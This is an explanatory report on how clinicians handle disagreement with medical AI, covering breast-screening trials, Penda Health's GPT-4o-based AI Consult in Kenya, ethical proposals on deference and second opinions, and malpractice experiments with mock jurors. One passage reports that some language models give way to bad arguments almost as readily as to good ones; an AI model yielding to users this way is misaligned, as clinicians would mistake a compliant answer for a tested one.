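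A tag could also lead radiologists to overlook a cancer that the model has missed. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, while those in the control group, who read without AI, found 25 among 107,164. The detection rate was almost half lower in the AI group, but with so few cancers, this may be due to chance.

More than half of the extra cancers found with AI (0.6 of the 1 extra per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases of DCIS would never become dangerous, so finding more of them can mean treating women who would have stayed well. DCIS made up 61 of the 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert (30%), compared with 19% of all cancers in the study. The increase in invasive cancers detected, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The most aggressive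 grade of invasive cancer was detected less often with AI (0.6 per 1,000) than without it (0.8 per 1,000).

Counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, is one way to test whether extra detections help. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. These figures are not yet available for PRAIM, but they are for MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

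The MASAI results are reassuring about AI in screening generally, but they tell us little about displays that contradict the clinician. The software in MASAI selected which examinations needed two readers and showed radiologists its findings as they read, rather than alerting them only when their reading disagreed with its own.

### The AI as a third reader

Screening programmes can also handle disagreement without interrupting anyone. In this design, the AI reads every examination independently, as a third reader alongside the two radiologists. If it flags an examination that both radiologists marked normal, the case goes to the consensus conference. The radiologists don't see the AI's result while they read, so it cannot influence their first judgment. Several people then discuss the conflict instead of one person settling it.

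The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial used this design for 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compares how the conferences handled flags from different readers. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among the recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
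|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

The conferences dismissed 95% of the flags that came only from the AI and 86% of those that came only from one radiologist, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. Examinations flagged by the AI and one radiologist were about seven times as likely to lead to a diagnosis as those flagged by both radiologists, but the conferences recalled fewer of the women in the first group.

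The conferences recalled 86 of the women whom only the AI had flagged. If they had recalled these women at the same rate as those flagged by a single radiologist, they would have recalled 267. Even if none of the additional 181 had cancer, 7% of the recalled women would have had it, twice the share among women recalled after a single radiologist's flag. This might suggest that the conferences should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

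But that average would not justify the additional recalls if the conferences had already recalled the women with cancer among those the AI flagged. The figures show more clearly that the conferences recalled many women on a radiologist's suspicion and found few cancers among them. Whether they dismissed too many AI flags depends on how many of the 1,800 flagged women they did not recall had cancer.

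Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried the same arrangement with different software at a German screening unit. They enrolled 15,356 women between August 2023 and February 2024. The two radiologists flagged 1,403 examinations for the conference, and the AI added 861. Recalls rose from 689 to 838, so the conference recalled 149 of the women flagged only by the AI and did not recall the other 712 (83%).

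Ten of the 149 had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly, so overdiagnosis is a concern here, as it is in PRAIM. The AI also failed to flag 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A conference that treated the lack of an AI flag as a reason to dismiss a radiologist's suspicion could have missed these 13 cancers.

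The German conference recalled nearly four times the share of AI-only flags that the Swedish conferences did, but found only slightly more cancers per 100 flags (1.2 against 1.0). The Swedish conferences may therefore have missed few extra cancers by being stricter. However, the software, thresholds and women screened differed, and ten cancers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In both studies, about 1% of AI-only flags led to a diagnosis, compared with 9% of PRAIM alerts. These rates are not directly comparable, because a third reader's flag counts as AI-only when both radiologists have passed the images, while a PRAIM alert can appear after only one has. Cancer is less likely when two radiologists have passed the images. PRAIM's threshold was also much stricter. Its model rated 1.5% of examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, while the AI flagged 5.5% in the Swedish trial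 and 8% in Lehnen's study.

The third-reader design also moves work to the conference. An alert takes about a minute of one radiologist's time, but a case flagged for the conference takes up several people's time. In Lehnen's study, the AI increased the conference's caseload by 61%.

### How many dismissed women had cancer?

Neither third-reader study has yet shown how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women long enough. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the Swedish researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

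The closest evidence comes from a British retrospective study. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with an AI for past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to settle the cases that needed arbitration, the British counterpart of a consensus conference. Their decisions could not affect the women's care, which had ended long before.

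The pairs overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 2,400 women, 93 of whom had cancer. The original screening had found cancer in 13 of the 93. Another 28 had interval cancers, and doctors found cancer in the other 52 at the next screening round, three years later. So 80 of the 2,400 women (3.3%) were diagnosed later, about four times the share in the whole sample (0.8%). At one centre, arbitration also covered women whom both readers had flagged, so the AI's flag was not always the only one.

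Overruling the AI was right in 96% of these cases, and recalling all 2,400 women would have meant about 25 needless recalls for every cancer found. But overruling the AI also removed most of its gain in flagging later interval cancers. Before arbitration, the AI and one human reader together flagged 32% of these cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

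Only some of the 93 were clear warnings that people ignored. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the women. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so it was right to recommend a recall but did not show the readers where the cancer was. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and in 20, it had marked the cancer along with harmless regions. The other four women each had more than one cancer, only one of which the AI had marked.

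### Why people dismiss correct flags

Those extra marks may have distracted readers from the right one. Earlier mammograms may also have misled them. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images available, compared with about half of all cases sent to arbitration in the AI part of the study. The AI did not use these images. A reader who saw no change since the last screening had a sensible reason to overrule the AI, though some cancers change very little in that time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should use earlier images, show fewer false marks and identify the type of abnormality. They also suggest telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer.

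The make-up of a conference may also make it more likely to dismiss examinations that only the AI flagged. In Lehnen's study, the conference consisted of the two original readers and a programme director. A radiologist who had flagged an examination could explain why, but when only the AI had flagged it, both readers were reviewing their own decision that the images were normal, and they may have anchored on it.

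Readers may also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. We can't test this with the Swedish figures, because the AI's flags may have looked less convincing on the images. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. Four French radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, after seeing a first reader's marks. The researchers decided at random whether those marks came from an AI or a colleague, and whether to reveal which.

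The odds that radiologists would correct a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI rather than a colleague. Revealing the first reader's identity also raised the overall correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the radiologists dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and, judging by the published totals, none from colleagues. The kinds of marks the AI made may partly explain why radiologists treated it differently, since many of its false alarms were harmless calcium deposits that they recognise easily. The AI in this experiment also raised many more false alarms than the human first readers, so the radiologists had good reason to doubt it.

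## What happened when disagreement alerts were used in primary care?

Breast-screening software checks a single yes-or-no judgment, but a primary care clinician may take a history, order tests, diagnose and prescribe treatment within 15 minutes, and can make a mistake at any step. The most detailed evidence on disagreement alerts in this setting comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which comments on possible mistakes.

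### Advice on request

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's record and chose the kind of feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use grew from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that its reach was about 60%.

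The button worked only for clinicians who already suspected they needed help. In interviews, some said they saved it for complex or ambiguous cases, so confident mistakes were the least likely to be checked. Obong'o and colleagues recommended that later versions not wait for clinicians to ask.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the first version. Even after asking for advice, clinicians made no changes in response to it in 62% of these visits. The panel considered 115 of the model's answers potentially harmful, and clinicians acted at least partly on 67 of these (58%). They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

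These clinicians appeared to follow bad advice more often than good advice, but the true difference is probably less alarming. When the researchers re-examined the 37 answers that the panel had rated as major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician "follows" advice like that by leaving the plan alone, so part of the 58% reflects errors that the clinician and the AI shared, not clinicians switching to a worse plan.

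Reviewers' standards also differed. Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 of the model's answers and found none unsafe, whereas at the panel's rate they would have found about eight.

### A check on every entry

The second version, launched in January 2025, runs during every visit. When a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers. The prompt includes a summary of local guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

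Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still keep their plan.

In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. A blood test had also shown anaemia with unusually small red cells, but the clinician had not included this in the diagnosis. After the model returned a red alert, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia.

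Much of the design work went into deciding when the model should read the notes. Penda had it read them when the clinician left a field, which was a reasonable sign that the clinician had finished with the field but had not yet acted on it. A check in the middle of an entry would have produced alerts about things the clinician was about to write. Penda had first considered waiting until the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back.

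This rule caused an unexpected problem in testing. A red alert about an earlier entry could appear while the clinician was typing in the next field. Clicking to acknowledge the alert also triggered a check of the current field, so the model flagged the half-written notes as incomplete with another red alert. Some clinicians got stuck in a cycle of pop-ups until engineers stopped acknowledgments from triggering a check.

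The threshold for a red alert also needed adjusting. Penda had to describe it in words and examples, whereas the makers of the German breast-screening model could choose a number because their model produces a score. Missing vital signs continued to trigger red alerts, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis safely without them. Missing details of the patient's history had also triggered red alerts. These were not unreasonable, but satisfying them all would have required far fuller written histories than was practical at Penda, so the team made that threshold more lenient. After launch, it also removed some mistaken alerts. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda does not routinely measure.

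At the start of Penda's rollout, 45% of visits produced a red result on the first check. The German model rated only about 1.5% of examinations highly suspicious, so alert fatigue is a much greater danger at Penda, and some clinicians there complained of it.

The yellow bell and the green tick were both late additions. The earliest design showed only red pop-ups, so it could not flag moderate problems without interrupting clinicians. It also showed nothing when the model had no concerns. Until the tick was added, clinicians could not tell whether the check had finished, so they waited in case an alert was coming.

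After launch, Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that answers were arriving late because so many clinics were sending requests at once. Engineers rebuilt the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to models that reason at length before answering, because even better advice is of little use after the patient has left.

Like the critiquing systems of the 1980s, AI Consult looks for faults in the clinician's plan. It does not record an independent answer first, so it may have missed some errors that the same model would have caught from the patient's findings alone. In the experiment on clinician input described earlier, GPT-4o named the right diagnosis far less often after reading a misleading list.

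### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each clinic. For the other half, the control group, it ran in "shadow mode". The model still checked their notes, but the software stored the results without showing them, so Penda could see which alerts these officers would have received.

Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check in at least one category was red. When a clinician changes the entry after a red alert, the model checks it again and usually returns yellow or green if the change fixed the problem. If the clinician changes nothing, the visit stays red.

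In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who could not, and the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally sound, so they looked for other explanations. Some alerts were slow or did not appear reliably. Some clinicians typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. OpenAI adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how serious a red alert was meant to be.

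Reviewers judged that two deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the model's advice. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician in the control group, so nobody could see the several red alerts the model produced. The other, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, saw a clinician with access to AI Consult during the first month. The model generated repeated alerts to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

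In March, Penda began an active campaign. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool and coached others every week. Managers praised clinicians who used it well. Each clinician also learned their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into, which surprised many of them. The rate dropped to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% in the control group. The technical repairs happened at around the same time, so the coaching does not account for the whole drop.

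Clinicians with access to AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group's stayed between 45% and 50%. By the end, 20% of visits with AI Consult finished red, compared with about 40% without it. On these rounded figures, at least half of that gap came from fewer visits starting red, and the rest came from clinicians resolving more alerts.

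Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned from the tool to avoid common mistakes. The first-check rate also fell for history entries alone, so early alerts about a patient's history preventing later ones about the diagnosis can't fully explain the drop. Clinicians may also have partly learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts, which is harder to rule out. Their notes were longer than the control group's throughout, at about 600 characters against 490 by the end.

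### Does the target reward deference?

A clinician can achieve a perfect left-in-red rate by following every red alert, including the wrong ones. The rate is similar to the corrected share from the first section, but it has no held share to balance it. One clinical officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An injection makes sense for that patient, but keeping the prescription would worsen the clinician's left-in-red rate.

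Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits for Korom and colleagues, so the model's final colour can be compared with the errors the physicians found. The figures cover both groups of clinicians.

| Final colour for that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
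| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. In more than half of the visits where diagnosis ended red, the physicians found no serious diagnostic error, so a manager who treated all of these visits as failures would have pushed some clinicians to revise acceptable diagnoses. The green tick is also less reliable than it looks, since the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where treatment ended green.

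The campaign still seems to have done more good than harm. During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 4% fewer treatment errors than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the following weeks, they made 13% fewer. If the target had mainly led clinicians to follow bad advice, errors should have risen. The same target would be dangerous with a less accurate model, though, and managers couldn't tell from it whether accuracy had declined. Penda could guard against this by having reviewers regularly judge a sample of red alerts and reporting how often clinicians act on correct alerts and how often they resist incorrect ones.

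### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

The main comparison in the quality-improvement study covers 1 March to 18 April 2025. To measure errors, 108 physicians rated 5,666 randomly selected visits from the whole rollout without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

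These are relative reductions, and the published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Clinicians would need to use the tool in about 14 visits to avoid one treatment error. The benefit is substantial if the ratings are right, but about half of visits still had treatment errors.

When two of the physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written. AI Consult encouraged fuller notes, which can make the same care look better.

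Visits with AI Consult took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. That is roughly 47 extra minutes of clinicians' time for each treatment error avoided, although clinicians also avoided other kinds of error in that time. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

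OpenAI had a clear interest in a good result. It paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and advised Penda on developing the tool. The raters didn't know which group each visit was in, which limits how far this interest could have biased their judgments, but independent confirmation was still important. The headline total of 39,849 visits seems wrong. The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579, and OpenAI reaches the higher total by giving the AI group 20,859 visits instead of 20,589. The error is too small to affect the findings.

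### The randomised trial

A more independent trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyse the trial. However, two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

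The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which group the patient's clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but before adjustment the AI group had slightly more failures.

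Adjustment was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. But adjustment turned a slightly worse result into an apparently better one, and the interval included the possibility of no effect, so the safest reading is that the trial did not detect a difference.

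The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those from the AI group higher. Their odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. But as in the first study, the panel was judging what clinicians wrote, and the software let them copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the wording.

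Measures of particular decisions improved less. The researchers found no significant difference in how often feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, or in how often clinicians prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real benefit. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient that Penda paid to run the model.

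### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The trial also provides the best evidence on what clinicians did when AI Consult interrupted them. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of all these responses unjustified.

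Refusals account for at most 232 of the unjustified responses in that last figure. The other 484 or more came from clinicians who followed the advice at least partly. Only 195 clinicians followed it fully, so at least 289 of the 573 partial responses were unjustified. The true number is probably much higher, because the panel had little reason to object when a clinician fully followed sound advice. The typical failure was therefore an incomplete correction. For example, a clinician might stop an unnecessary drug but not order the test that the model also suggested. The left-in-red rate can miss this, because a partial correction may turn a red alert yellow.

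This is strong evidence of under-reliance. At most 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate and could have misled clinicians, while 918 were at least mostly sound. The pooled clinician-first experiments showed the same imbalance.

The 71.6% may still overstate the problem. The panel saw the notes but not the patient, and a clinician may have known that the patient could not afford a test or had already tried a drug. The internist who criticised a Dutch GP's treatment from the records alone made mistakes of this kind. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being necessary. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

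She also described a case in which a yellow alert changed a child's care. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose had a cold. The alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She listened again, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect. She could follow the alert by doing a check on the spot, without having to accept a diagnosis.

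### Why patients may not have done measurably better

Such cases are too rare to shift an average. Most people visit a primary-care clinic with illnesses that pass quickly or respond to simple treatment. Even a meaningful improvement in reasoning may therefore change outcomes very little, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

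A rough calculation shows that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors in every 1,000 visits, as the first study implies, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, failures would fall from about 20 per 1,000 patients to 16. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

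Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. The child with anaemia might have seemed just as well two weeks later without the extra diagnosis, and untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause harm. Better prescribing could also look less beneficial than it is if patients who expect an antibiotic and do not get one are more likely to seek care again. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones.

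The control group may also have performed better than a typical one. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and the first version of AI Consult had been available throughout its clinics the year before. Because the trial began so soon after the first study, some control clinicians had presumably just spent weeks using the second version. They also worked alongside colleagues who still had it. Anything they learned and retained would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

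Clinicians often didn't follow the alerts, which probably narrowed it further. The researchers added no incentives to follow them, because they wanted to test the tool under routine conditions, and clinicians fully followed fewer than one red alert in five. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen to patients if clinicians acted on more of the sound advice.

Another possibility is that AI Consult improved the records more than the care. Better ratings for notes and little change in specific prescribing decisions would fit that explanation. Researchers could test it by observing consultations or examining patients independently, instead of relying on notes that the tool helped to shape.

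## Who should decide when the disagreement remains, and who is blamed?

A clinical officer at Penda can keep the original plan after a red alert, and a radiologist in German breast screening can reject an alert on their own. Both systems leave the final decision to the clinician. Some ethicists doubt that this is always best for patients, and research with mock jurors suggests that clinicians will be blamed if they decide badly.

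### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Ethicists have proposed three main answers. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) calls them deference, overruling and the second opinion.

The case for deferring to the AI rests on its overall accuracy, but the relevant figure is how often it is right when it disagrees with the clinician. As an earlier section showed, an AI that is right 90% of the time may be right in only a third of its disagreements with a very good clinician. Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who takes evidence seriously will adopt the verdict of a better-performing AI, although they worried that this would leave patients with less say. Grote and Berens considered a harder case, in which a dermatologist and an AI classify the same lesion differently with similar confidence. They thought deferring would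 seem reasonable even then, since the AI had probably learned from several experts' opinions.

Official guidance mostly favours letting clinicians overrule AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants a human to be able to override the model in nearly all medical decisions, and the World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI systems. This keeps a responsible person in charge, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that such guidance doesn't specify when to overrule. A clinician who dislikes algorithms can reject a reliable system every time and still comply with the guidance.

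One paper found little research on patients harmed because someone wrongly overruled a medical AI, so it illustrates the danger with a rollercoaster crash. The British breast-screening study is a closer example. Its readers overruled the AI for 93 women who had cancer, although those decisions could not affect anyone's care.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*). Under this rule, a second physician must give an opinion whenever an AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. If the AI agrees, nobody needs to do anything more.

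Their argument starts with a disagreement between two doctors. The physician in charge answers for the final diagnosis, so they can't dismiss a colleague of equal standing without a justification. The two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. The physician can't do this with an AI. Some techniques show which features influenced the AI, but the doctor still has to interpret those features, so any reasons are partly the doctor's own. The physician therefore can't responsibly ignore the AI's warning, but can't question it either. If they adopt the AI's diagnosis and it is wrong, they alone are responsible.

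Kempt and Nagel compare an AI that disagrees with the physician to a colleague who gives a conflicting opinion and then dies before the two can discuss it. They say we would not let the physician simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. The comparison works for responsibility but is less convincing about accuracy. If the colleague was usually right in such cases, giving the opinion a lot of weight would still be better for the patient.

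Part of Kempt and Nagel's argument is also out of date, because they assumed that an AI would not respond to a doctor's reasons. Current language models do respond, but Lopez and colleagues found that some give way to bad arguments almost as readily as to good ones. A conversation with such a model looks like an exchange of reasons but doesn't reliably test them, and the model still can't be held responsible.

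### What a second doctor adds

On a yes-or-no question, a second doctor has to side with either the first doctor or the AI, so the second doctor's answer settles the case. Asking a second doctor therefore produces more right answers than deferring to the AI only if the second doctor is right more often than the AI in disputed cases.

Suppose again that the first doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. They disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of these. A second doctor who is also right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of both, would settle about 21 of the 26 correctly. If the AI were right 99% of the time, it and the first doctor would disagree in about 21 cases. The AI would be right in 20 of them and the second doctor in only 16 or 17, so the rule would give three or four fewer right answers than following the AI.

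Assuming that the two doctors err independently also overstates the value of the second opinion, because a scan that misled one radiologist is more likely than most to mislead another with similar training. Pozzi and colleagues similarly object that the rule seems to rely on the second physician not sharing the first's limits and biases.

The other common objection is time. In the example, a quarter of all patients would need a second doctor. A strict threshold would reduce that number, and Kempt and Nagel suggest counting the AI's answer as a disagreement only if it deviates too far. But they concede that using AI only as a check gives up much of its speed. They also accept that the rule depends on experts being available, and that where there are none, the need for care matters more. The rule would not work at Penda, where red alerts are common and there is usually no doctor present.

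Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, challenge the assumption that agreement needs no justification. Two doctors, or a doctor and an AI, can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, by coincidence or through a shared mistake. They argue that if disagreement calls for a second physician, agreement does too, and diagnosis would then be slower with AI than it was before. Their premise is sound, since a display that flags disagreement can't reveal an error that the clinician and the AI share. But it doesn't follow that every case of agreement needs the same scrutiny. A hospital could have a second clinician check a sample of these cases.

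Physicians could also evade the rule by asking the AI first and fitting their own diagnosis to its answer. In a blog post about their paper, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel suggest software that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis, as a clinician-first display does.

### Asking what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues reject all three answers as general policies. They describe a 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. A CT scan shows a small blood clot in a minor lung artery. An imaginary AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers close monitoring without drugs. Clinical guidelines don't settle the disagreement, because small clots may not need treatment and blood thinners can cause serious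 bleeding.

Deferring to PE-TER would ignore what Dr Parker knows from the bedside, where the patient looks stable and is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. Overruling PE-TER could waste what it has learned from similar patients. Consulting a second physician would take time, and that physician might recommend a third treatment.

The three approaches, in their view, share some mistaken assumptions. One is that every disagreement needs resolving, and another is that the way to resolve it is to pick an authority. The approaches also treat agreement as safe and disagreement as a contest. Pozzi and colleagues would have the clinician ask where the disagreement comes from:

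- Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, since only Dr Parker has seen the patient.
- They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, for example in judging how much an old bleed matters.
- They may be protecting the patient from different things. Full treatment guards against another clot and monitoring guards against bleeding, so both plans are cautious.

The right response depends on the source of the disagreement. The clinician might repeat a test, look for more evidence, change a dose, refer the patient to another specialist or ask what the patient cares about most. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also think the disagreement obliges the clinician to be open with the patient about the clot and the choice. They conclude that medicine should not have one standard protocol for all such conflicts.

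This describes treatment decisions better than the other approaches do. It resembles the "negotiating" of the intensive-care clinicians who accepted part of an AI's recommendation, and it raises the same doubt, that a compromise between two plans may be worse than either. It helps less with a mammogram that a radiologist must either pass or send to a conference. Although the proposal avoids naming an authority, Dr Parker still makes the decision, so in practice it is a more thoughtful way of letting the clinician overrule the AI.

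Amoei and colleagues, whose invented hospital appeared earlier, offer a more quantitative alternative. Their 2026 framework assigns a workflow based on the relative accuracy of the clinician and the model and how much their errors overlap. The advantage is that a hospital would choose its policy before any dispute arises. By the arithmetic above, a much more accurate model strengthens the case for deference, while disagreements are worth reviewing if the clinician and model are similarly accurate but err on different cases. However, the overlap is hard to measure, and even an audit of 1,000 cases is usually too small. The two measurements also don't determine who should answer to the patient when the chosen workflow fails.

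### How mock jurors treat a doctor who overruled the AI

Bettelheim (November 2026) reported in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that disagreeing with AI could put doctors at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. Michael Bernstein and colleagues had published the main research behind the report in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest that turned out to be lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether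 participants learned its error rate.

A second experiment used the brain-bleed case to test whether the order of reading mattered. In both versions, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Some of the 282 participants were told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others were told that the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the result. The participant count comes from the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

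| Experiment | What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found it | 73% |
| 2026 | The AI found it; radiologist read once, with AI | 75% (106 of 142) |
| 2026 | The AI found it; radiologist read first without AI, then with it | 53% (74 of 140) |

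In the lung-cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist.

In every version the radiologist was wrong, so the experiments measure only the penalty for overruling an AI that turned out to be right. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to end up in court over it. Participants also gave individual verdicts on short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the differences between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

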